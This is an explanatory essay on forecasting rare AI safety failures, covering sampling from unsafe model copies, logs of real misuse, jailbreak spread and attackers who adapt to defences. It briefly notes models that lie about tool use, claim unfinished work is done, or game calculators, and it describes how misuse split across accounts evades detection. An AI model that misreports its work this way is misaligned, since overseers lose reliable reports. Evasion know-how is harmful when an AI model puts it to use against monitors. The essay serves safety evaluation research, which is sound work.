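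The method can also help testers decide how to spend money. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive model that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

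The method requires test prompts from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, and Jones and colleagues say they studied only attackers who don't adapt. Suppose one deployment prompt in 50,000 uses a new jailbreak that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores contain no information about the jailbreak, and the line would still give a worst case of 1.7%.

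### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues work on one prompt at a time. Instead of waiting for a safe model to produce a harmful response, they make an unsafe copy that does so often, then correct for the difference. If the original model writes response x to prompt c with probability P(x|c), and the unsafe copy does so with probability Q(x|c), the original's chance of a harmful response is the average, over responses from the copy, of

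[P(x|c)/Q(x|c)] × h(x),

where h(x) is 1 if a judge rates the response harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the copy writes once in 100 tries and the original once in a million counts as one ten-thousandth of a case.

The researchers make the copy by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. They find this pattern by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless examples. They can keep the copy close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token, by letting the copy write only the first few tokens before the original takes over, or both. An automatic search picks the combination expected to give the most stable estimates.

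With 1,000 samples per request, the results generally matched those from 10,000 samples of the original model. The team needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with only 500 samples. But by the 3/N rule, 10,000 samples can't distinguish a rate below about 3 in 10,000 from zero, and the comparison excluded requests for which the original model had produced nothing harmful. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the method's much smaller estimates, some below one in a million, are right.

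The formula is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every response the original can. In practice, the copy also has to produce the important ones often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the original gives harmful instructions plainly once in a million tries and inside a story ten times in a million. The copy gives them plainly half the time but uses a story only once in a million tries. A sample of 1,000 from the copy will contain about 500 plain answers and almost certainly no stories, so the estimate will be about one in a million when the true rate is eleven in a million. If one story did appear, it would have a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 1%.

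Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They train the copy by changing the model's parameters. The training uses a score for how close a response is to the rare event, so they don't need examples of the event itself. During training, they check whether a few responses are starting to dominate the estimate and, if so, hold the copy closer to the original.

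Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million that depended on particular tokens appearing in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including training. On GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for 128 samples per estimate, but GPT-2 Small is a tiny model from 2019, and the larger model in the study had only 2.6 billion parameters. The events also had to be simple enough to verify, and it is much harder to create a training score for whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

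Logit Path Extrapolation, another method from 2026, mixes the original model with a less safe copy in varying proportions. At each token, it combines the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The tester measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at proportions where compliance is common, then extends the trend to the original model alone. If the mixture complies 10% of the time when the original has 40% of the weight, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%, the forecast for the original is 0.01%.

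Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with a copy altered to stop it refusing. They took requests that had failed 100 times and tried to predict which would work at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and did better than importance sampling. This shows it can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each one's exact rate. The method also depends on the trend staying straight all the way to the original model, which has been observed but has no theory behind it. If a coded request works on the original only when the model happens to decode it, the request might work just as rarely on a copy that never refuses, and the tester would have no frequent successes from which to draw a line.

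Methods that use a less safe copy also need access to the model's internals or token probabilities, so outside evaluators can't use them on most commercial models. Their estimates apply only to the exact prompt tested, and an attacker can make a harmful answer much more likely by rewording the request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most successful rewording.

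The team suggests estimating the risk of many prompts and using the results to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a larger set. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The prediction worked well when they used 30% of the rewordings to predict the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so different versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. A real attacker can also make a request that nobody tested.

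### Estimating rare failures without access to the model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only the responses of the model under test. RareTrap uses a second model to turn random numbers into short strings of tokens, which gives every possible prompt a definite probability. It then sends these strings to the model under test as prompts.

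The method reaches rare behaviour in stages. It scores the responses by severity, keeps the prompts that produced the worst ones, and makes small random changes to those prompts to get a new set whose responses are at least as severe. Then it raises the severity threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, and 40 of the final 200 prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 40/200, or one in 5,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 5,000 prompts to find one case.

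Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for extremely long responses and, in the open-weight models, also endless repetition. These faults waste computing power and are easy to score on a scale. Misuse is harder to score because two refusals may look equally safe even if one prompt is much closer to getting a harmful response, and the method then can't choose between the prompts.

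The estimates also varied substantially depending on which second model supplied the prompts. Eshra and colleagues present the estimates as a controlled way to compare models and say they shouldn't be read as rates in deployment. Attackers write prompts with a purpose, so a string that RareTrap would almost never generate could be one that thousands of people copy from a forum.

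## Missing users, new capabilities and attackers who adapt

Past traffic represents future misuse only if four things are true. The misuse has to leave a record, and the developer has to recognise it as misuse. The records the developer can use have to resemble those it can't use. Attackers also have to keep behaving as they have.

A developer with enough access could check how well its records describe current misuse. Checking how well the records predict future attacks is harder because attackers respond to what the developer does.

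### Misuse that leaves no usable record

OpenAI's forecasts leave out opted-out users and all Enterprise, API and Codex traffic. If the missing users misuse models as often as everyone else, leaving them out does little harm to an estimate of the misuse rate. If a share c of all conversations is available for testing and has a misuse rate of r₁, and the remaining conversations have a rate of r₂, the overall rate is

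c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₂.

Suppose 80% of conversations are available and 20 in every 100,000 of them contain misuse. If the missing 20% are similar, the overall rate is also 20 per 100,000. If misuse is five times as common among them, the overall rate is 36. The developer can't learn anything about the rate in the missing conversations by measuring the rate in the available ones more precisely.

Misuse may be more or less common among the users missing from the records. Attackers can easily opt out, and the API is well suited to running large operations by script. But many people opt out because they are discussing their health or their work, and employers may monitor business accounts. Misuse through the API does happen. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes OpenAI cases from February 2026 in which people used ChatGPT and API access for romance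 scams, fake legal services and influence campaigns.

A developer could measure part of this gap without adding anyone's chats to a test set. If its misuse classifiers already scan opted-out and API traffic, it could publish the share of messages they flag in each group. Williams and colleagues don't report such a comparison. For customers with zero data retention, the developer could at most count flags as messages arrive, because it would have no conversations to replay later.

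When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has a record of it. This matters less for forecasting attacks on a hosted product, since the unrecorded attacks target a different model. But an attacker can practise on an open-weight model until a prompt works, then try only that prompt on the hosted model. The hosted model's log would contain one competent attempt and none of the failures that led to it. People who are content with an open-weight model today may also switch to a hosted model if it becomes much more useful to them.

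Some operations use several models at once, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes this as increasingly common. *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (Axios, 2025) gives two examples from that report. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. In both cases, OpenAI's logs would contain the preparation but not the result.

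OpenAI also confirmed that one actor it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had recently flagged, according to Axios. A test built from only one company's records would leave out what that actor did with the other company's models.

### Misuse that looks like ordinary traffic

A recorded attack is useful only if somebody notices it. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's moderation classifier with Detoxify, an open-source classifier for toxic text, on the same public conversations. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the team read examples that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic.

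These figures allow a rough estimate of what both classifiers missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two separate samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If the two classifiers make independent errors and raise no false alarms, the true share of toxic messages is

8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73% ≈ 13.2%.

Together, the classifiers flagged 10.46% of messages, so they would have missed about a fifth of the toxic ones. OpenAI's classifier alone would have missed more than half.

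Neither assumption quite holds. False alarms make the estimate too high, but it will be too low if both classifiers tend to miss the same messages, as two classifiers that look for openly offensive text probably do. Toxicity is also a poor measure of misuse. Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the toxic user messages in WildChat, while a polite request for malware may not be toxic.

Splitting an operation into pieces, as GTG-1002 did in its espionage campaign, makes it even harder to detect. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that were developing malware and concluded that one Russian-language operator was running several of the accounts through proxies, which hide where a connection comes from.

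Random sampling is particularly bad at finding misuse spread across several accounts. Suppose an operation uses ten harmless-looking conversations in ten accounts, and the developer samples one conversation in 1,000. The chance that the sample includes at least two of the ten is about one in 22,000, so reviewers would almost never see enough of the operation to recognise it. Investigators who link accounts can find such cases but can't tell how common they are.

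### The people who used WildChat

Outside researchers have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. Zhao and colleagues collected the conversations through a free service they ran on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Users didn't need an account.

Free access probably attracted some people who couldn't use ChatGPT directly or didn't want to pay for it. Of the conversations, 21.6% came from the United States, 15.6% from Russia and 10.0% from China. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% involved help with creative or other writing and only 6.7% involved programming. About three-quarters of all conversations used GPT-3.5, and the rest used GPT-4.

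Public collections also differ from one another. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat logs, found a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, but 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A researcher's estimate of toxic use could therefore differ by a factor of about two depending on which collection they treated as typical.

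A small number of people can dominate the attacks in such a collection. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. They counted seven prominent ones, which appeared 9,845 times in total. A single prompt for erotica accounted for 3,903 of these, all from 211 users, or about 18 uses each. If those users had found a different website, the collection would contain a noticeably different set of attacks.

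Newer public data isn't necessarily better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, examined a larger release of WildChat that runs to July 2025. After the study removed 677,000 conversations, 2.5 million remained, from 1.8 million addresses. That is about 1.4 conversations per address, compared with about five in the original release. The later months contain huge spikes in conversations and addresses, which the study attributes largely to activity that isn't real conversation. It therefore uses only data from before September 2024.

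### What old public chats cost a forecast

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much accuracy a forecast loses when it relies on WildChat. They replayed 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They compared the rate of each fault in these replies with its rate in the model's real traffic, then did the same for forecasts made from recent private conversations.

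The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the forecasts from recent private data. If a fault really occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, an error of 2.44 times means a forecast of about 24 or about 4, while an error of 1.75 times means about 18 or about 6. The difference in accuracy was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00014).

WildChat was worse at predicting which of two models would show more of a given fault. It was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is weak evidence about a large difference between models, and not enough to choose between two close candidates.

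The companion blog post by Sheahan and Carroll gives larger errors for what looks like the same experiment. They explain in a footnote that they ran the analysis on additional models.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error on misaligned behaviour | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Same, when the grader can't read the model's reasoning | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

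If each model counts equally, the two extra models must have had an average error of about 5.3 times, with or without access to their reasoning. The lists of faults also differ slightly; for example, the blog post leaves out evaluation awareness. The paper's 2.44 covers forbidden content as well as misaligned behaviour, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.6.

The rows on reasoning matter to outside evaluators, who usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Without that access, the average error was only moderately higher, and in the paper the difference could have been due to chance. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model really believed.

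Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories of fault as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming that unfinished work is done. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat contains almost no long tasks with tools, so models in its conversations rarely have such a task to misreport.

However, the 37-fold figure probably doesn't describe a typical forecast. Five models and 19 categories make 95 forecasts, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so only about five can have missed by more. If the 37-fold figure is based on ordinary averages, a few of the agent-related forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 100, while most were far closer.

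The old conversations did reveal one new fault. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the rate it did in real use, although the fault didn't exist when people wrote those prompts. Old prompts can trigger faults that come from the model's training, but they don't contain the kinds of attack that users invented later.

The experiment also can't measure the effect of the missing users, because it checked predictions against ChatGPT traffic with the same gaps as in OpenAI's other forecasts. The 2.44 is the error in predicting one incomplete sample from another. Williams and colleagues add that WildChat may be better for predicting OpenAI's models than other companies' models, since its conversations came from older versions of ChatGPT.

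### Fifteen models and the comparison with Petri

A public collection lets researchers give every company's models the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained behaviour it considered misaligned. The researchers gave it no list of faults to look for, because companies disagree about what a model should refuse.

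They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models through artificial conversations. Petri is designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight, over many turns. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

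This is surprising because WildChat conversations are so ordinary. About 67% of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without claiming to know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both methods measure the general quality of a model's behaviour.

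The explanation based on common faults needs fewer assumptions, since few of the WildChat conversations can have involved high stakes. Researchers could test it by ranking the models on Petri's most serious scenarios alone. If that ranking no longer agreed with the WildChat ranking, common faults would probably explain the original agreement.

Much of the agreement could also arise because newer models generally did better on both tests. Any two measures that improve over time will rank old and new models in a similar order. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would be more informative.

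The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They repeated the ranking with the older o3 as judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check wouldn't detect a preference shared by the company's models. Even a fair ranking wouldn't show which model best resists a determined attacker, because the prompts weren't selected as attacks.

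### The precedent in intrusion detection

Researchers in network security faced a similar problem in the late 1990s. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, compared programs that watch a computer network for signs of a break-in. Real network traffic was too private and sensitive to distribute, so the laboratory generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks.

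In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that nobody had shown that the artificial traffic affected the programs as real traffic would. The laboratory said the artificial traffic resembled traffic at Air Force bases, but published few of the statistics behind that claim. McHugh estimated that the network, which supposedly contained hundreds of workstations, carried a few tens of kilobits per second. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second.

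Real networks also carry a lot of malformed and accidental traffic, some of which looks like an attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the simulation left this traffic out. A detector could therefore raise few false alarms in the test and many more on a real network. A chat test would have the same problem if its harmless prompts didn't include the kinds of messages from novelists, security researchers and confused users that resemble misuse.

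The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The laboratory inserted about 300 attacks into ten weeks of data: 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, 99 attempts to put a service out of action, 64 probes for weaknesses and 34 attempts to get in from outside. On real networks, probes were by far the most common. McHugh concluded that a detection rate averaged over the laboratory's mix was very unlikely to match performance in the field. The evaluators played down the combined rate, but the sponsor wanted a single number for comparing systems.

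The laboratory's staff defended their data in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann. The paper describes both the background traffic and the attacks as realistic, and presents a new testbed that made such evaluations easier to run. McHugh argued that anyone who tests in an artificial environment has to show that the environment didn't affect the outcome, for example with a pilot study. He argued that the published record didn't show this, but he didn't prove that the results were wrong.

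OpenAI's comparison of WildChat with real traffic is the kind of validation McHugh asked for, at least for ordinary faults in a model's replies, but not for simulated attackers.

McHugh also noticed that a developer could easily adapt a detector to the test. In the test phase, 85 of about 100 attacks targeted three machines. A team that watched only those machines would have had fewer false alarms and might have scored better without being any better at detecting attacks. McHugh did not accuse any team of doing this. He worried more broadly that systems tuned to the test's mix of traffic would perform worse on a different mix. Attackers on a real network have an incentive to create such a difference.

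### How attackers respond to a block

Email spam is the classic case of attackers who adapt. Early filters worked well because spam contained telltale words. Spammers then added innocent words and broke up the suspicious ones with punctuation, and once filters could detect those tricks, spammers found new ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. It argues that methods that only track gradual changes in data aren't enough, because here the changes depend on the classifier.

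In their model, changing a message reduces the adversary's payoff. The adversary looks for the change that gets the message past the classifier with the smallest loss, and makes it only if the gain from succeeding is greater than that loss. A spammer, for example, won't disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything. A defence can therefore stop some attackers even if it is possible to beat.

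For the same reason, a successful block can make past traffic less representative. Suppose a model has 1,000 attackers, who can choose among three jailbreak tactics that take 1, 5 and 20 hours to get working. Of the attackers, 900 are curious people willing to spend 2 hours, 90 are fraudsters willing to spend 10, and 10 are spies willing to spend 100. At first, everyone uses the one-hour tactic.

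The developer blocks that tactic. The curious people give up, and the fraudsters and spies move to the five-hour tactic. The number of attackers has fallen by 90%, which is a real achievement, but those who remain are far more dangerous on average and use a tactic that was absent from the old log. If the developer also blocks the five-hour tactic, only the spies continue. A replay of the original traffic would still consist almost entirely of the curious people's attempts.

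Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary knows exactly how the classifier works. Real attackers have to guess, so they may stick with a blocked tactic or abandon one that still works. WildChat contains some evidence that many people kept using a famous jailbreak prompt even though it usually failed. "Do Anything Now" had 531 users, the most of any prominent jailbreak, but its success rate was the lowest, at 15.83%, compared with 38.42% for the next lowest.

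The success rates are rough, because Zhao and colleagues counted a success whenever a classifier flagged the reply as toxic. This measure works better for prompts seeking erotica than for general-purpose jailbreaks, which might produce harmful advice in polite language. Still, attacks by people who copy famous prompts are probably easier to predict from old logs than attacks by people who write their own.

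### Whether updating the test can catch up

If attackers respond to each defence, a developer can keep collecting new traffic and updating its defences and tests. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when such repeated updating stabilises. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, counts adversarial attacks as an example of performative prediction.

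Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arrives once the model is in use. At each step, the developer chooses the parameters that would have worked best on the data produced by the previous version:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t)).

The process is stable when retraining produces the same model, because that model already has the lowest loss (a numerical penalty for errors) on the data that results from its use.

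Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the model can't cause a large change in the data. Strongly convex means roughly that the loss is shaped like a bowl with one clear lowest point. If any of these three conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

A simplified example shows why the strength of the attackers' response matters. Suppose attackers have two tactics, A and B, and at each update a developer divides its defensive effort between them in proportion to how often each appears in the latest traffic. When the developer splits its effort evenly, attackers split evenly too. For each percentage point of effort that the developer moves to A, k percentage points of attackers move to B.

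If the developer starts with 70% of its effort on tactic A and k is 0.5, A's share of attacks falls to 40%. The developer cuts its effort on A to 40% to match, and A's share rises to 55%. Later updates bring it to 47.5% and then about 51%, approaching an even split. If k is 1.5, A's share falls to 20%, rises to 95% at the next update and soon swings between 0% and 100%. In that case the developer is always prepared for the previous round, and a test built from the latest log measures the tactic that attackers have just abandoned.

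More encouragingly, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods converges to stability no matter how the data respond to the model. These methods learn continually from new data, and their average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In the example, a developer could avoid the swings by adjusting its effort in ever smaller steps.

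These theorems are hard to apply to chatbots. The loss of a large language model isn't convex, so the 2020 guarantee doesn't cover it. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always leads to the same data, whenever it is deployed. But attackers learn and share what they have learned, so a model released a second time would face better attacks than the first time. At a stable point, the developer has no reason to change its model given the attacks it now sees, but those attacks could still do a lot of damage.

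### New capabilities bring new goals

Attackers can also change their behavior when a model gains new capabilities, even if the developer has blocked nothing. If a model can't write working malware, people who need malware have little reason to keep asking it. When a new version can, many of them may start using it.

A replay of old traffic would miss these newcomers. Suppose one message in a million asks the old model for a certain kind of help, and the new model's abilities raise that rate to 50 in a million. A replay of 100,000 old messages would probably contain no such request, while 100,000 new ones would contain about five. Even if the new model helped every time, the replay's forecast for this fault would most likely be zero.

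Williams and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be read as evidence that the method can withstand a sudden change in what models can do, and that recent traffic may not match what a more capable model will receive. A model that gains the ability to control a computer would be a much harder case than the chat models in their study. The errors on agent-like faults in the WildChat experiment give some idea of how much harder.

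### What the threat reports show

OpenAI's published investigations are the main public evidence on whether attackers change their methods, and much of it suggests that they keep using old ones. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and that attackers continued to "bolt AI onto old playbooks". Help Net Security likewise describes the fraud and influence operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report as using long-standing tactics.

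This evidence overstates how much attackers stick to old methods, because familiar methods are easier to catch. These investigators also mostly use "tactic" to mean how attackers deceive their victims, whereas test designers need to know how attackers phrase requests to the model. A scammer can run the same romance scam for a decade while changing prompts every week.

There are also signs of change. The October 2025 report describes the return of a banned influence operation, probably of Russian origin. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States, a tactic the investigators thought was new. The same accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across several social media platforms.

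Most of those requests would look ordinary in a log, because many honest businesses also want help automating their social media accounts. The operation could therefore grow and change its methods without sending any message that a classifier would flag as an attack.

Together, the reports suggest that attackers' broad aims change more slowly than their tools. A developer can reasonably expect fraud, phishing and propaganda to continue, but has much less reason to expect attackers to keep using the same wording, accounts or division of work between models.

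### How far resampling and expert attackers help

To avoid relying on old logs, developers can sample their traffic more often and pay skilled people to invent attacks that nobody has used yet.

Fresh samples help most when a new attack is already spreading. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a typical pattern: somebody discovers a jailbreak and shares it online, and many others adopt it. To study how well detectors work as new jailbreaks spread, the project assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks for each day came from archived copies of a website that listed current ones. Most other collections have no dates, so researchers can't use them to test whether a detector trained in March still works in June.

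The age of the sample can matter a lot while an attack is spreading. Suppose a new jailbreak appears in 2 of every million messages and its frequency doubles every week. After six weeks, it appears in 128 per million. A sample of 200,000 messages taken at the start would contain 0.4 examples on average, while one taken after five weeks would contain about 13. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conversations were about six to 15 weeks old when it measured GPT-5.4's real traffic, so there was room to use a more recent sample.

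Even the most recent traffic comes from people using the old model. A developer could release the new model to a small group first and resample from that group's traffic, which would show how people respond to the new model. But the first users may include few attackers, and an attacker who finds a weakness has an incentive not to reveal it until everyone has access.

Expert attackers can work on the new model before anyone else sees it. They can find weaknesses that no log contains, and the time they need gives a rough idea of how much effort others would need. In the example with the curious people, fraudsters and spies, an expert might discover the five-hour tactic before the developer blocks the one-hour tactic. The developer would then know what the fraudsters were likely to try next.

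Experts can't say how many attackers will adopt the tactics they find, so their results support a range of scenarios instead of a single forecast. Suppose known tactics succeed 2% of the time and experts find a new one that succeeds 30% of the time. If no real attackers adopt it, the overall success rate stays at 2%. If a tenth of attempts use it, the rate rises to 4.8%, and if half do, it rises to 16%. The developer can't use old traffic to choose among these rates, so it would have to plan for the range and narrow it using data from the first weeks of real use.
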